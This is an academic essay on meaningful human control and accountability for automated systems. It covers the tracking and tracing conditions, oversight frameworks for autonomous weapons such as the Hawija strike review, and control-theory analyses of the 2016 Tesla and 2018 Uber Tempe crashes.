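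One could reply instead that a racist order is not a relevant moral reason, so a van that follows it fails the tracking condition. But someone would then have to separate the relevant reasons from the irrelevant ones before ranking them, and the scale does not help with that. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. The theory does not address who has the right to settle such disagreements, which is a question of legitimacy.

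### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system mistook the large white vehicle for a piece of sky. Autopilot could steer and brake in some conditions, but the driver had to watch it constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved within its known limits and had warned the driver several times.

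The tracing condition casts doubt on this defence. The manufacturer knew the technical limits but placed the responsibility on the driver. The driver may have accepted it on paper, but perhaps nobody had trained him to supervise such a car, and a name like "Autopilot" can encourage people to overestimate what the system does. He may also have overestimated his ability to stay alert. If so, nobody both understood the system and recognised their responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio concluded roughly this, and inferred that the driver was not fully responsible for the accident.

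The tracking condition gives a more surprising result. The car responded well to the driver's nearest reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, and it had no way to recognise that he was unable to intervene. It therefore did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings and went a long stretch without using the controls to keep himself safe.

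Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided that it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons. A car that reliably avoids lorries serves its driver's plan better than one that responds only to the pedals. This contradicts the usual assumption that people lose control to a machine as it does more.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but it needs two qualifications. First, one of the missing functions was a check on whether the driver was paying attention, which would have involved little extra driving by the machine. Second, changes that improve tracking may harm tracing, because a more capable car may be harder for anyone to understand and its driver gets less practice.

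The word "control" may also be too strong for what the tracking condition requires, which is only that the system respond to people's reasons. A passenger with a good taxi driver gets home safely because he responds to her reasons, but we would more naturally say that she relies on him than that she controls him. She can at least object if he takes a wrong turn, whereas a system can meet the tracking condition even if nobody is able to object to what it does.

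### Which reasons count

So far "reasons" has covered intentions, plans, laws and values. Veluwenkamp thinks this broad use hides the difference between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but no normative one.

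Much of the literature on tracking requires systems to respond to intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, using Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, on which the theory is based. They say that a drug addict who acts very effectively on her desires still lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control is plausible because it draws on their account, then a system must track normative reasons as well.

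The van driver might keep to a legal 30 km/h past a school because she thinks it is closed for the holidays, when in fact children are coming out. The van would keep its speed if it tracked her intention, but would slow down if it tracked her normative reasons.

Veluwenkamp's other argument is a more serious objection. Supporters of the theory also want the tracking condition to help show who is responsible, since the person whose reasons the system follows would be the one who controls it. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position. The children outside the school give the driver, the software designer and the mayor the same reason to slow the van down. The driver then has no reasons that the designer lacks, so knowing which reasons the van responds to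 does not identify who controls it.

He sees three possible solutions. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out many moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, but then the theory loses the support of the work on responsibility. The third, which he prefers, is to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

Taking that option weakens the claim that companies and states are controllers. A van that slows down for children is responding to the children, and the city also wanting it to slow down does not show that the city controls it. The city keeps a special role only where its decision creates the reason. The limit on this street is 30 because the council chose 30, and if the council chooses 20 tomorrow, the van ought to slow down. That is a real form of control, but it covers much less than all of a society's values.

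Kozlovski objects that a car which tracked only normative reasons would be intolerable in some situations. For example, a gambling addict might ask his car to take him to a casino, where he would lose his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it does not follow that the car should refuse to drive him. Some motivating reasons seem to deserve respect simply because they are the passenger's own, and Veluwenkamp's proposal does not specify which ones.

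### Reasons that favour no single action

Even if a system tracks exactly the right reasons, those reasons may not settle what it should do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either, so tossing a coin would not be a sensible way to choose. More information or computing power would not help, because the two careers are good in different ways and no common unit measures both.

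Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale overlooks cases like that of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. He might negotiate with them or punish them, and he must weigh deterrence against reconciliation. A program that gave each consideration a number and calculated the ideal response would imply a precision that the situation does not have.

This criticism is only partly fair to the scale. Kozlovski suggests that the scale needs a measured value for each reason, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and things can be put in order without a unit. However, the order shows only how near a reason is, not how much it matters. Suppose the van has time to deliver only one more item, either a wheelchair part or a wedding dress. Both customers' reasons are at the same distance, so the rules don't produce an answer. If the distances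 differed, the rules would produce one, but it would be a bad answer because it would rest on distance alone.

Underdetermination also makes the tracing condition harder to meet. Kozlovski describes a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A over patient B when the reasons allow either choice. If the doctor asks why, the explanation may be A's age. That is a reason to choose A, but it does not explain why A's advantages should outweigh B's. To justify the decision as her own, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in. If she does not know them, she may also be less inclined to challenge the recommendation.

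Designers could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but if these cases are common, the system will not be of much use. Kozlovski mentions two ways for people to decide. They can arbitrarily adopt one precise version of a vague standard or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes, commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason for it. Kozlovski leaves it to future research whether either would work in a machine. Until then, someone's tie-breaking rule will settle these cases. If a programmer at the van's manufacturer writes that rule, the programmer has chosen between the wheelchair part and the dress, probably without knowing it.

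### Who checks the van?

Suppose the city lowers the limit from 30 to 20 after an accident, but the van's map still shows 30. The van no longer tracks the city's reasons, so by the theory's own standard control over it has diminished. But the tracking condition does not make anyone responsible for noticing the error, or require that anyone have the power to demand the van's records or order a correction. A vehicle can therefore respond to a state's norms even if no official can inspect it. The norms themselves are not a forum in Bovens's sense, because a forum must be able to question people.

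The 2018 theory offers some help here. It requires a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, which implies that somebody verifies it, and holds that designers should consider training, licensing and institutions. But it doesn't specify who the verifier is. Santoni de Sio, one of the theory's founders, later joined Verdiesen and Dignum in criticising the account for lacking a governance level. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, replies that later work has at least partly filled this gap, because distant influence now includes social institutions.

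This reply shows that regulators have a place in the theory but leaves open whether they have any particular powers over the van, which is what the charge was about.

### Frameworks for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, which states the situations in which it can work and those in which it ought to. People and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. People should have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Finally, it should be possible to link the software's actions to decisions that people made while aware of their moral responsibility.

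Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply these properties to a company that screens job applicants by automated video interview. Software scores each candidate's words, voice and facial expressions, and the employer sets the pass mark. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The researchers hold that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and that nobody's authority should exceed their ability. The hiring manager has full authority to decide whom to hire, but if she merely signs off on the software's list, she lacks the ability to match. This test would also be useful for the Tesla driver, who had the authority to take over at any moment. The researchers also want the company to log relevant human decisions, so that an investigator can trace a rejection back to the people who chose the training data and the pass mark.

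Designers could also use the moral design domain to handle the case of Kozlovski's gambler, by specifying that the car should not evaluate a passenger's choice of destination. This does not resolve ties among the remaining reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a system can be under the control of some people and still produce results that society at large finds unacceptable.

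Calvert adds a map of who can influence a system, and a procedure for drawing it. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. The designers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the system operates come next. Government, regulators and society are furthest out. For each of these, the designer asks what influence they have, through whom it reaches the machine, and whether they know enough to use it well. For the van, this would bring in the dispatcher at the depot and the supplier of the van's map, who do not appear in the two rules.

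The map also includes ways for control to improve over time, which the original conditions hardly cover. Calvert calls it proximal updating when the driver gains experience or the software learns from use, and distal updating when somebody further away deliberately changes the system, for example by retraining drivers, sending out new software or tightening a regulation. The city's new speed limit would reach the van through distal updating. Calvert also asks for redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in when the driver and the software both fail, and notes that the theory had not included it before.

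Calvert sketches how a hospital might use the framework for diagnostic software. The designers would first establish whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. They would then require a physician's approval before treatment, have the software raise an alert when its confidence is low, and revise the arrangement with doctors, regulators and patient groups. These steps are sensible, but Calvert does not report a trial of them in a working hospital.

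The framework handles tracing better than tracking. Calvert admits that the tracking condition is harder to capture, because designers must define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. The framework includes regulators who can enforce rules, which partly answers the charge that nobody can correct anything. But society, the most distant party on the map, acts mainly by pressuring the others. Calvert observes that this often takes a trigger, such as the way the system has performed, which in the van's case might mean an injured child.

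## Oversight in technical, social and governance layers

A system can meet the tracking condition even if nobody has the right to question the people who run it. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum designed their comprehensive human oversight framework for autonomous weapons to fill this gap. It combines controls in three layers (technical, socio-technical and governance) and three phases (before, during and after use). Their objection to the theory of reasons is narrow. Santoni de Sio's earlier work with Mecacci allowed a company or a state to count as a controller, but it described no institution through which either could find out what the machine had done. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires such an institution because it needs a forum.

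The law of war shows that norms can exist without a forum that holds states to them. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), humanitarian law protects civilians and binds states, but no forum can make binding decisions about the harm that autonomous cyber weapons do. Even if an engineer built a cyber weapon that fully complied with this law, the state using it would not have to explain an attack to anyone with power over it.

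Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), adds a practical argument for oversight as well as meaningful human control. Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the ability to cause or prevent an outcome, and nobody has that ability over a weapon that people cannot stop after launch. The argument depends on her definition of autonomous weapons, taken from two Dutch government advisory bodies, which covers only weapons that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. Someone who insists on control over each attack, as Article 36 does, could accept that definition and conclude that armies should not launch such weapons.

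### Three accountability gaps

If an autonomous drone destroys the wrong vehicle, there may be nobody able or willing to explain what happened. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum distinguish three reasons for this.

- **Technical accountability gap:** the drone's design makes it impossible to retrieve information about its decisions, so the operator has nothing to base an explanation on.
- **Socio-technical accountability gap:** the information exists and an expert could read it, but the operator lacks the skill or knowledge to interpret it. She may also lack the motivation, if she expects that nobody will ever ask.
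- **Governance accountability gap:** the operator could explain the strike, but no institution presses her, her commander or the engineers to do so.

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. Better logs do not help an operator who cannot read them, and a well-trained operator with perfect logs may still have nobody to report to. The governance gap also harms people at the bottom of the hierarchy, who lack protection when the real failure was an institutional decision or omission. Having to give an account does not imply guilt. An officer who has to explain a strike may have done nothing wrong, and a proper forum lets her show that.

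Verdiesen, following the philosopher Udo Pesch, observes that engineers work for the market, the state and science at once and have no clear forum of their own. They rely instead on professional codes, which often have little institutional force, so the moral effects of a design may be examined only after people have started using it.

### The nine blocks

The three layers come from an existing model of cyberspace. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is people working with the machine, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. Combining these layers with the three phases gives nine blocks, and each must contribute something for people to keep control and be able to account for it.

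| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Supervisory institutions, with clear roles for those who must answer and those who may ask | Supervision of the operation while it is under way | A forum that can demand an account and impose a sanction if the account is poor |
| Socio-technical | Operators who know the system's limits and set suitable bounds on its use | Operators who understand what the system is doing and can supervise it | Operators who can inspect what the system did and account for it |
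| Technical | The right input, such as the borders of the permitted area | A feedback mechanism that reliably compares results with goals | Output that people can verify, along with the process behind it |

The researchers then looked for the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use in each block.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Post-mission review |
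| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air control | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Missile guidance, if any | Battle damage assessment |

The UN or NATO issues the mandate, which sets the mission's tasks but gives no details about the use of weapons. Those details come at lower levels, in the rules of engagement, the lines of command and the borders of each unit's area. The weapon control status then fixes the level of control over a particular weapon.

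While the mission runs, planners and commanders work through the targeting process, the chain of decisions that Ekelhof studied. A forward air controller can control a weapon's release more or less tightly. Some missiles correct their course in flight, but most weapons are "fire and forget", with no feedback after launch.

Afterwards, the battle damage assessment establishes what the weapon hit and what else it damaged. The unit files an after-action report each time it uses a weapon, and the military police pass it to the public prosecutor. After the mission, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the result, including the rules of engagement and the number of times Dutch forces used weapons. A second review may follow five years later, but only if the government asks for one.

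Every block has something in it, but the quality varies a good deal. The prosecutor receives a document about each use of a weapon, while parliament receives a summary of a whole mission. The government decides whether there is any further review.

### How a fault spreads

The blocks depend on one another, from the top down before the weapon is used and from the bottom up afterwards. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the weapon's available settings, so a vague mandate can lead to a badly configured weapon. After use, the damage assessment feeds the after-action report, which should in turn feed the post-mission review, so a poor photograph may lead to parliament hearing a false account.

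Verdiesen and her colleagues worried most about the governance layer during use. If no independent institution watches the operation, operators may supervise the weapon less well, and nobody outside the military can later confirm that the after-action report is accurate. The forum that reviews the mission then has to rely on the military's word.

A Dutch air strike in Iraq gives some idea of how layered oversight works in practice. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), a letter to parliament, recounts that Dutch forces bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija on the night of 2 June 2015. At least 70 civilians died. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the town, puts the number at 85 or more. According to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the Dutch had approved the strike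 after American investigators advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The defence minister later told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if there were concerns about the risks, but an independent commission under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the pilot had no say in the matter.

The operation involved no autonomous weapon. The estimate was wrong before the aircraft took off, and nobody in the middle of the operation could catch the error. Parliament then received a description that included a safeguard that did not exist.

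### Two gaps for an autonomous weapon

In the framework, a weapon with executive autonomy chooses its own means but not its goals. The blocks before use can stay much as they are because people still write the mandate, the rules and the target criteria. Most of the blocks after use can also stay, since people can still assess the damage, report on the strike and review the mission.

While an autonomous weapon operates, it runs its own feedback loop and determines how to reach its goal, so no operator controls its specific actions and no one fills the role of a forward air controller. No independent institution oversees the weapon during this phase either. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum link the lack of operator control to the socio-technical accountability gap and the lack of institutional oversight to the governance accountability gap.

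The first finding follows almost directly from the definition of the weapon. If a machine chooses its own actions and nobody can stop it, no operator controls those actions. The researchers leave open how well an operator could keep up with the speed and complexity of weapons that accept some human input.

The finding about institutions is more interesting, but I doubt that autonomy causes the gap.

 

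No outside institution monitors the Dutch military's targeting process, even when the weapon is a crewed F-16. Planners could use the same process for an autonomous drone, and it would still lack independent oversight. Autonomy makes this more serious because it removes people who might have noticed a problem and refused to go on, but the weakness the framework identifies already exists in ordinary military practice.

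### From the review back to the next mandate

A control system needs feedback, but at the governance level the Dutch feedback loop is often open. Commanders can change the rules of engagement after reading the after-action reports because the military controls both. But the UN or NATO writes the mandate, while the post-mission review is national, and it is hard to get one country's lessons into a multilateral document. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum recommend closing this loop so that each review informs the next mandate.

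Verdiesen's thesis describes how feedback would work, using a checklist from research on citizen feedback at the World Bank. The checklist covers the purpose of the feedback, the people who give it and act on it, the process, the tools and the setting. Parliaments, courts, auditors and professional bodies would supply the findings. She does not count campaign groups or the general public as forums, because they have no formal power to judge or punish, but she wants them represented on the committees.

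She illustrates the loop with an invented case. An autonomous weapon protects soldiers clearing explosives from a road. It may attack if facial recognition identifies the people behind a rock as enemy fighters with 99% confidence. It finds three people and attacks. A review afterwards shows that it was 100% confident about two of them and 97% about the third. Auditors discover that the technical requirement applied to the group's average, which was exactly 99%, so the weapon met it despite falling short for the third person. The manufacturer corrects the requirement, and a weapons review committee examines the system before anyone uses it again.

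Such committees exist because Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Verdiesen lists nine countries that have a review procedure, and she proposes an international standard with more frequent reviews for autonomous systems. This would be a sensible way to feed lessons back into a weapon's design, but the original gap would remain, because weapons committees don't write UN mandates and so can't add those lessons to them.

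### The Glass Box

To fill the two gaps during use, Verdiesen turned to a method for checking a system without looking inside it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes setting explicit limits on an opaque system's inputs and outputs. If both stay within the limits, the system counts as respecting a given value in that context.

In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms and the norms into checkable requirements. Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of a bank's mortgage software. Fairness between the bank and a customer might mean that the bank must not refuse a loan as unaffordable if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Fairness between customers might mean that two people get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than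 $100, and their loans differ by no more than $5,000. Privacy might mean that the bank asks only for information that the customer also gives the tax agency. Other people would choose other norms, and the method makes these choices visible so that people can argue about them.

In the observation stage, people or software check whether the system meets the requirements. The designers have to decide how strict these checks should be. For example, a rule meant to keep mortgage lending fair might cap interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the bank can charge up to 6%, but when it falls to zero, the bank can charge no interest. A cap set two points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Comparing every decision with all earlier ones would reflect the idea of fairness more faithfully, but would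 be very slow.

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies the method to an unarmed military surveillance drone. The drone has three norms: stay within the area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid an area where the enemy may jam or disrupt electronics. Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map, decent weather and the borders of all three areas. If a border is missing, they request it and check again. They then calculate the route, get approval and send the drone. After it lands, somebody compares the actual route with the planned one and with the three norms, and records any violation in a debriefing report, which can lead to changes in the norms for the next flight.

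The researchers simulated these steps in Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language in which tokens move between states as events occur. The simulation shows that a team can state such norms before a flight and check afterwards whether they were followed, without understanding the drone's software. This helps when the manufacturer keeps the software secret.

The worked drone case does not fill the gaps, though. Verdiesen and her colleagues assume that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, so nobody can see a violation as it happens or intervene. Their diagram puts monitoring in the column for use, but in the worked case it takes place after landing. The drone's own organisation also does the checking, so the demand for an independent institution remains unmet. In the thesis's version of the case, the drone is the "actor" and the mission debrief is the forum. A drone cannot explain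 or justify anything, so under Bovens's definition the actor would have to be the person who planned or approved the flight.

The three norms are also very simple. Each is a line on a map, and Verdiesen and colleagues took them from existing military practice instead of deriving them from values. A norm against excessive harm to civilians would be harder to specify, because whether harm is excessive depends on the military advantage expected at the time, which a line on a map can't represent. The researchers acknowledge that the case is a toy example, and leave privacy and vaguer norms to later work.

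### What the 2024 thesis tested

Verdiesen writes in her thesis that she did not have time to validate the framework, the drone simulation or the feedback checklist. She had presented the framework to academic, military and industry experts and improved it in response, and journals had published it after peer review. She also conducted three expert interviews, in which a Delft professor discussed the framework's academic relevance, and an aerospace researcher and two air force drone operators described how real missions work.

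Her main empirical study was about values. She invited 33 specialists to an online discussion, 14 took part, and 12 gave usable answers. They considered the armed drone that protects soldiers on a road, this time in a case where it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. They ranked six options, discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again.

Both before and after the discussion, the group preferred a drone that only warns the soldiers, followed by two versions that ask permission to attack, then two that attack automatically, and last the view that none of the options was acceptable. Only the two automatic versions swapped places. After the discussion, the group slightly preferred the one that identifies people by face with 99% confidence to the one that only recognises weapons.

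Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes which options people find acceptable, but the evidence is weak. It consists of one swap in the ranking among 12 people, most of whom said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. The stable part of the result is more informative, since these specialists ranked every option in which a human decides above every option in which the machine does. The discussion also produced a useful disagreement about the 99% figure, which military participants thought made the system more reliable and an expert in computer vision thought was too uncertain.

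For extra validation, she asked four outside experts to comment on these results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work. None of this tests whether the nine blocks help anybody find a failure of control. One test would be to give investigators the table and the files on past strikes, and see whether they spot problems that investigators without the table miss.

### Could an outside body oversee a mission?

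An institution that oversees weapons during use would have to act quickly and see secret material. The Netherlands already has bodies with some of these features to oversee its intelligence services, which shows that secrecy does not rule out independent oversight. One of them, the TIB, rules on requests to use certain powers before an operation. Another, the CTIVD, checks during and after the operation whether the services keep to the rules, according to the TIB's annual report for 2025. The TIB handled 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025.

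The intelligence services blamed the oversight system for slowing them down, according to about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act*. A temporary law then replaced some prior approval of cyber operations with binding supervision during and after them, which is close to what the framework calls for in its empty block. But the TIB (2025) reported to parliament that ministers started applying the law late because the CTIVD was short of space and capacity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that an oversight layer has technical, human and organisational needs of its own.

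An autonomous weapon fires too quickly for a committee to approve each shot. In Trabucco's fictional strike, even the operator had only fifteen seconds. But "during use" can also mean during a campaign, and the framework does not distinguish that from during a single strike. Dutch F-16s flew about 3,000 missions against Islamic State and used weapons more than 2,100 times. An outside body could have compared incoming damage assessments with the estimates and suspended a type of strike when the two diverged. This would not have saved anyone in Hawija on the first night, but it might protect people in towns struck later.

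Secret intelligence from allies would be harder to oversee. The Hawija strike relied on an American assessment, and Just Security highlights intelligence sharing between allies as one of the lessons of the Sorgdrager report. A Dutch supervisor with access to every Dutch file would still have depended on what the Americans chose to share.

### What a filled block proves

Hawija also shows that a filled block in the framework's table may mean little. The detachment commander wrote an after-action report. In March 2025, two months after the Sorgdrager commission had published its findings, video footage from the morning after the strike came to light. The commission, which had never seen it, reopened its inquiry. According to a later letter from the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, a separate inquiry traced what had happened to the footage, partly to establish what the commander knew when he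 wrote his report. The block for the after-action report would have looked the same whether or not he had seen the footage.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, criticises people for invoking a "human in the loop" without specifying what the human reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Specifying these details would also improve the nine blocks, which currently give the same entry to a post-mission review that relies on the military's own summary and one with access to the raw footage.

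An institution can also have many principles but no procedure for applying them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's rules for buying software, using a hypothetical AI targeting system as an example. The Pentagon has extensive guidance on responsible AI, but its buying process does not turn that guidance into mandatory planning documents or review gates. The study rates the coverage of human oversight as partial. The framework's table is useful here because anyone filling it in would notice that the guidance was never made into a binding instrument.

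Dutch parliamentarians eventually got much of the oversight that the governance layer should provide after use. They voted for an independent inquiry, which found that senior officials had withheld important information from them or shared it incompletely, even years after the strike. The defence minister accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations. The commission delivered the addendum to its report in January 2026, more than ten years after the strike.

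## Control through limits and feedback at several levels

A control engineer might describe the Dutch parliament after Hawija as a controller with a faulty sensor, because it had the authority to act but received reports that were late and partly wrong. Safety engineers have analysed organisations this way for decades. In their models, legislatures, company managers and machine operators are all controllers, and an accident means that together they failed to keep a dangerous process within safe limits.

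### Levels of controllers

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges these controllers in levels. Government passes laws, and regulators and industry associations turn them into rules. A company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn the policy into plans, and its staff follow the plans when they run a hazardous process, such as carrying out a chemical reaction or sailing a ship. Information should travel back up through work logs, incident reports and accident analyses.

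The levels change at different speeds, with technology moving faster than management and management faster than law. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically need six to ten years to develop a detailed safety rule, which is one reason lawmakers have shifted towards general duties, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards. Companies then decide the details, which puts decisions closer to the people who know the work, but someone above the companies still has to find out what they do.

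Rasmussen also explains why safe organisations become unsafe without anyone intending it. Workers try to save effort and managers try to save money, and both push the work towards the limit of what is safe. A well-designed plant has several defences, so removing one usually has no visible effect, and nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people dealing with its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made choices that seemed sensible within their own area. An ordinary slip by one person was then enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen thinks another slip would have caused it later if that one had not happened.

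Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on this work. Her hierarchical control structure has one column for the people who develop a system and another for the people who operate it, with legislators and regulators above both. Each level constrains the level below and relies on reports from below to check whether the constraints hold.

She illustrates the need for constraints with a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and started to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low setting, so the reactor overheated. Every component had worked as its designers intended, but the engineers were responsible for requiring that water be flowing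 before the catalyst was added, and they had not done so.

### What a controller needs

In control theory, a controller needs a goal, a means of action, a model of the system it controls, and feedback about that system's current state. The nine-block framework for weapons shows the layers of oversight, and these four conditions help test whether the people in each layer can do their job. The table applies the conditions to the testing of self-driving cars.

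| | Operator in the car | Manager at the company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Finish this trip without hurting anyone | Improve the software without endangering the public | Keep testing on public roads acceptably safe |
| **Means of action** | Steering wheel and brakes | Staffing, training, discipline, design changes, a halt to testing | Permits, conditions, suspension |
| **Model** | What other road users do, and what the car will and won't do by itself | How the software fails, and how operators behave after weeks of uneventful driving | How companies test, and what pushes them to cut corners |
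| **Feedback** | The view of the road, and alarms | Camera footage, incident reports, records of takeovers | Applications, crash reports, inspections |

Someone who meets only three of the conditions can still appear to be in control. For example, a regulator who can suspend a company at a day's notice has a powerful means of action, but without feedback she will use it only after something has gone badly wrong. The operator's mental model is also harder to build than it seems, because she has to understand the software as well as the road.

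Rasmussen adds commitment to the list. A manager may have everything in the table and still put the timetable first.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

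| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
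| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking on hold for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm, and a plan to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. As a result, it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction, although she was walking steadily across the road.

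Uber built in the one-second hold because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software waited whenever only hard braking could avoid a collision. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal to her that it had begun. By the end of the second, braking within the software's limit could no longer prevent the crash. The design ruled out braking hard merely to soften the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

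The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but closed-course tests by a British research group were consistent with its results. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so both could run together.

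The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

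### What Uber and Arizona knew

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators (Fortune, 2019). Uber's lone operator had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she used a phone.

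A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber had another way to notice. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's footage. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

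Uber also failed to use what its staff knew. Operators told investigators that they met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. The training therefore reflected how pedestrians behave better than the software did. Uber had no safety division at the time, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

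Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and imposed no conditions beyond those for ordinary vehicles. The federal road safety agency's guidance invited developers to submit reports on their own safety, but the agency didn't require or assess them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. Arizona had the power to suspend Uber's testing, and its governor did so eight days after the crash, but before the crash the state had almost no feedback about how Uber tested.

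### What each model finds

Under the single-operator model, control failed when the operator looked down, because she had a clear view, working brakes and adequate training, and she broke a rule she knew. The NTSB partly agrees. It names her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, but it also lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to reliable machines as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

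The hierarchy shows a failure at every level and the missing condition for each. The operator cut off her own feedback, and the software's alarm came too late to restore it. Managers had cameras but rarely used them, and their model of operators did not allow for boredom. The engineers' model of the road left out a common kind of pedestrian, and the state had hardly any feedback. Rasmussen's account of drift also fits well, because switching off Volvo's brakes, delaying Uber's and removing the second operator each solved a real problem but took away a defence.

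His claim that some other slip would eventually have caused the accident is usually impossible to test, but here the 18 earlier phone violations lend it some support. Uber had good reason to expect that an operator would be looking at a phone when the software failed.

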